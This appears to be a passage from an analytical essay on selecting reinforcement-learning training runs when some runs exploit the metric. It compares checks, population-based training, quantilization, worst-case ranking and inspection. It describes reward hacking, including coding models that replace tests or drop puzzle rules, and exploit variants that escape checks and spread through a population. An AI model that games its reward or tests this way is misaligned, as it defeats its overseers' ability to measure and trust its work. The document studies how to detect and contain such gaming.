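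If the check flags most runs from one recipe, the runs that pass are also more likely to be exploit runs. Suppose the check catches 90% of exploit runs and never flags an honest one. If 5% of a recipe's runs are exploit runs, a run that passes has a 0.5% chance of being one. If 90% are, the chance rises to 47%. The reply therefore recommends using a good check to find and abandon bad recipes, instead of retraining with random recipes until something passes.

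### Why repeated choice weakens a check

Selection has the greatest advantage over training when the developer uses the check once, on finished runs. Wahi distinguishes a single choice by a fixed evaluator from repeated adaptation to that evaluator, where each round can build on the errors found in earlier rounds.

PBT works in the second way. Suppose the developer stops members from copying any model that the check flags. The weight updates don't depend on the check, but the check determines which weights survive. Training between copy steps produces new variants of an exploit, and a variant that the check misses can spread through the population in about seven rounds under the earlier assumptions. The check then has little value as a final test, because every surviving lineage has already passed it many times.

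Repeating the same check probably adds little, since a check is more likely to miss an exploit because of how it looks than by chance. If misses were purely random, an exploit run with a 10% chance of escaping each check would escape three in a row only once in 1,000 times. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* gives another reason to check early: weak models may be less able than strong ones to fake a test. A developer could use one check during PBT and keep a different one for the end.

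Developers can also use selection in training, by fine-tuning a model on outputs that a scorer has chosen. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested this on models with planted faults, using a separate reward model as the scorer. This fine-tuning reduced reward hacking in 65% of runs and a broader form of misalignment in 75%, but reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in only 10%. Choosing outputs with an outside scorer can therefore reduce one fault while making another worse.

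### Ranking by the median or the worst result

An exploit that works only occasionally rarely changes a run's median score. The Q\*bert bug worked in 27% of the top run's games. If the developer scored each run on nine games, an exploit with that success rate would raise a run's average 94% of the time but determine its median only 6% of the time. Scoring more games would raise the first probability and lower the second.

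The median doesn't help against an exploit that works most of the time, as in run D or seed 7. It is also almost useless for pass-or-fail problems, since every run that passes more than half of them has a median of "pass". On tasks where the goal is rare successes, such as finding new proofs, it would ignore those successes.

For coding models, a more useful alternative is to score each training run on several kinds of test and rank the runs by their worst scores. In the invented example, run D's worst score is 31%, on the hidden tests, and run C's is 72%, so the rule selects C. This works only if at least one kind of test resists the exploit.

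The worst result is also noisier than the average. Suppose a run's true pass rate is 70% on each of five sets of 100 problems. The standard error of its overall pass rate is about 2.0 percentage points, while the standard deviation of its lowest pass rate is about 3.1 points. Ranking by the worst result therefore makes it harder to detect small differences between runs that don't exploit the metric. It also favours runs that are equally good at everything over runs with one weak area.

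*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related idea to a language model's answers. It lowers an answer's reward more when that reward is more uncertain, to make the score a cautious estimate. This works if the penalty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. If many runs used the same exploit, the exploit might look typical and escape the penalty, while a run with a legitimate but original solution could lose points.

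### Choosing below the top or training fewer runs

Another approach is to keep the score but follow it less closely. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a version called quantilization, which picks at random from the top fraction q of options. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), explains that this makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a random pick from all options. If 5% of runs are exploit runs, a random pick from the top 10% has at most a 50% chance of being one, however high the exploit runs score.

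The table compares several selection rules. The last column gives the expected V of the chosen run if no run has an exploit, under the same normal model as before.

| Rule | Chance of keeping an exploit run | Expected V without exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Top run of 50 | 92% | 1.59 |
| Top survivor of 50, after a check that catches 90% of exploit runs and has no false alarms | 22% | 1.59 |
| Random pick from the top 5 of 50 | 49% | 1.21 |
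| Top run of 10 | 40% | 1.09 |
| Random pick from the top 25 of 50 | 10% | 0.56 |
| Top run of 2 | 10% | 0.40 |
| Random run | 5% | 0 |

A random pick from the top half of 50 runs is about as safe as the better of two runs, and the chosen run is somewhat better. But picking from 50 runs requires 25 times as much training. If training is expensive and there is no check, training fewer runs usually makes more sense.

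Quantilization fails if exploits are common. If at least 10% of runs use an exploit that outscores all runs without it, the top 10% may consist entirely of exploit runs. The guarantee also weakens when selection is repeated. For example, truncation selection in PBT is a repeated form of quantilization with q at 20%, since weak members copy a random member of the top 20%. An exploit can still take over the population.

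*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers that imitated the human demonstrations scoring highest on a flawed reward. The tasks were a car, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The quantilizers did better on the true goal than agents trained to maximise the flawed reward, all of which gamed it. In two of the three tasks, however, they did somewhat worse than agents that imitated all the demonstrations. In the third, imitating only the top 1% worked substantially better than imitating them all, but imitating a larger share made little difference. The demonstrations may have contained less gaming than a pool of training runs would, because people supplied them.

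A softer rule selects candidates at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. Khattar and colleagues gave each movement a probability proportional to exp(β × score / σ), where σ measures the usual spread of scores and a larger β means stricter selection. With 75 candidates, the best settings raised the share of attempts that completed the task safely from 48.7% to 53.0% for one simulator error and from 47.8% to 52.2% for another. The gain was only about one percentage point for a third error, and no single β was best for every error.

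Unlike quantilization, this rule doesn't cap the chance of selecting an exploit run with a very large lead. Suppose nine honest runs score 70%, one exploit run scores 93% and σ is 5 points. With β at 1, the exploit run has a 92% chance of being selected. A random pick from the top five would select it 20% of the time.

It's also hard to know how far to limit the number of runs. On one group of robot tasks that involved avoiding people, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. But Khattar and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results. Across all 60 cases, safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the number of answers at which true reward peaks, but it requires true-reward data. A developer who had that data for every training run could use it to choose the run directly.

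Limiting the number of runs can even raise the chance of keeping an exploit run. In the earlier example where 2% of honest runs beat the exploit, that chance is 45% with 25 runs and 2% with 200.

### Keeping several lineages

In PBT, a developer can make a takeover of the whole population less likely by dividing it into isolated groups. In the earlier example, where each of 40 members has a 5% chance of finding an exploit, a single population has an 87% chance of a takeover. With four isolated groups of ten, each group has a 40% chance, and the chance that all four are taken over is 2.6%.

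The exploit group would still have the highest score, so keeping other lineages helps only if the developer also has a check or an independent measure that identifies those that don't use the exploit. It doesn't help if the exploit is so easy to find that it appears in every group.

Keeping groups separate also stops honest improvements from spreading between them, but copying less often doesn't necessarily lower performance. Doulazmi and colleagues varied the interval between copy steps and found that 50 million training steps worked best on the Humanoid task and 25 million on HalfCheetah, compared with the usual one million. Most of the versions that copied less often beat training without any copying.

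However, their method with several copying frequencies doesn't isolate its groups, since two of a group's eight members can take weights from other groups at each copy step. If a run with an exploit kept the best score, its weights could therefore spread to every group, although more slowly than in ordinary PBT. To contain the exploit, the developer would have to inspect incoming models or block the transfers, and blocking them would probably lose some of the performance gain.

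### Inspecting the winner

A developer can inspect runs in order of score, starting with the highest, and keep the first one that passes. This keeps the same run as inspecting the whole pool and taking the highest-scoring run that passes. With 50 runs and an inspection that catches 90% of exploit runs, it takes about three inspections on average instead of 50, and the chance of keeping an exploit run is still 22%.

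The time saved can go into more careful inspections. If these catch 99% of exploit runs, the chance of keeping one falls to 2.5%. Inspection lowers legitimate performance only slightly unless the inspector rejects good runs. Wrongly rejecting the best of ten exploit-free runs and keeping the second-best lowers expected V by about 0.4 standard deviations.

The less often a model uses the exploit, the more outputs the inspector needs to read. For the run that hacked in 28% of attempts, ten random outputs would contain at least one hack 96% of the time. The inspector would probably notice the missing rule if they compared each solution with the original puzzle, but would miss it if they looked only for replaced tests. If a model hacked in 1% of attempts, the inspector would need to read about 300 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing a hack.
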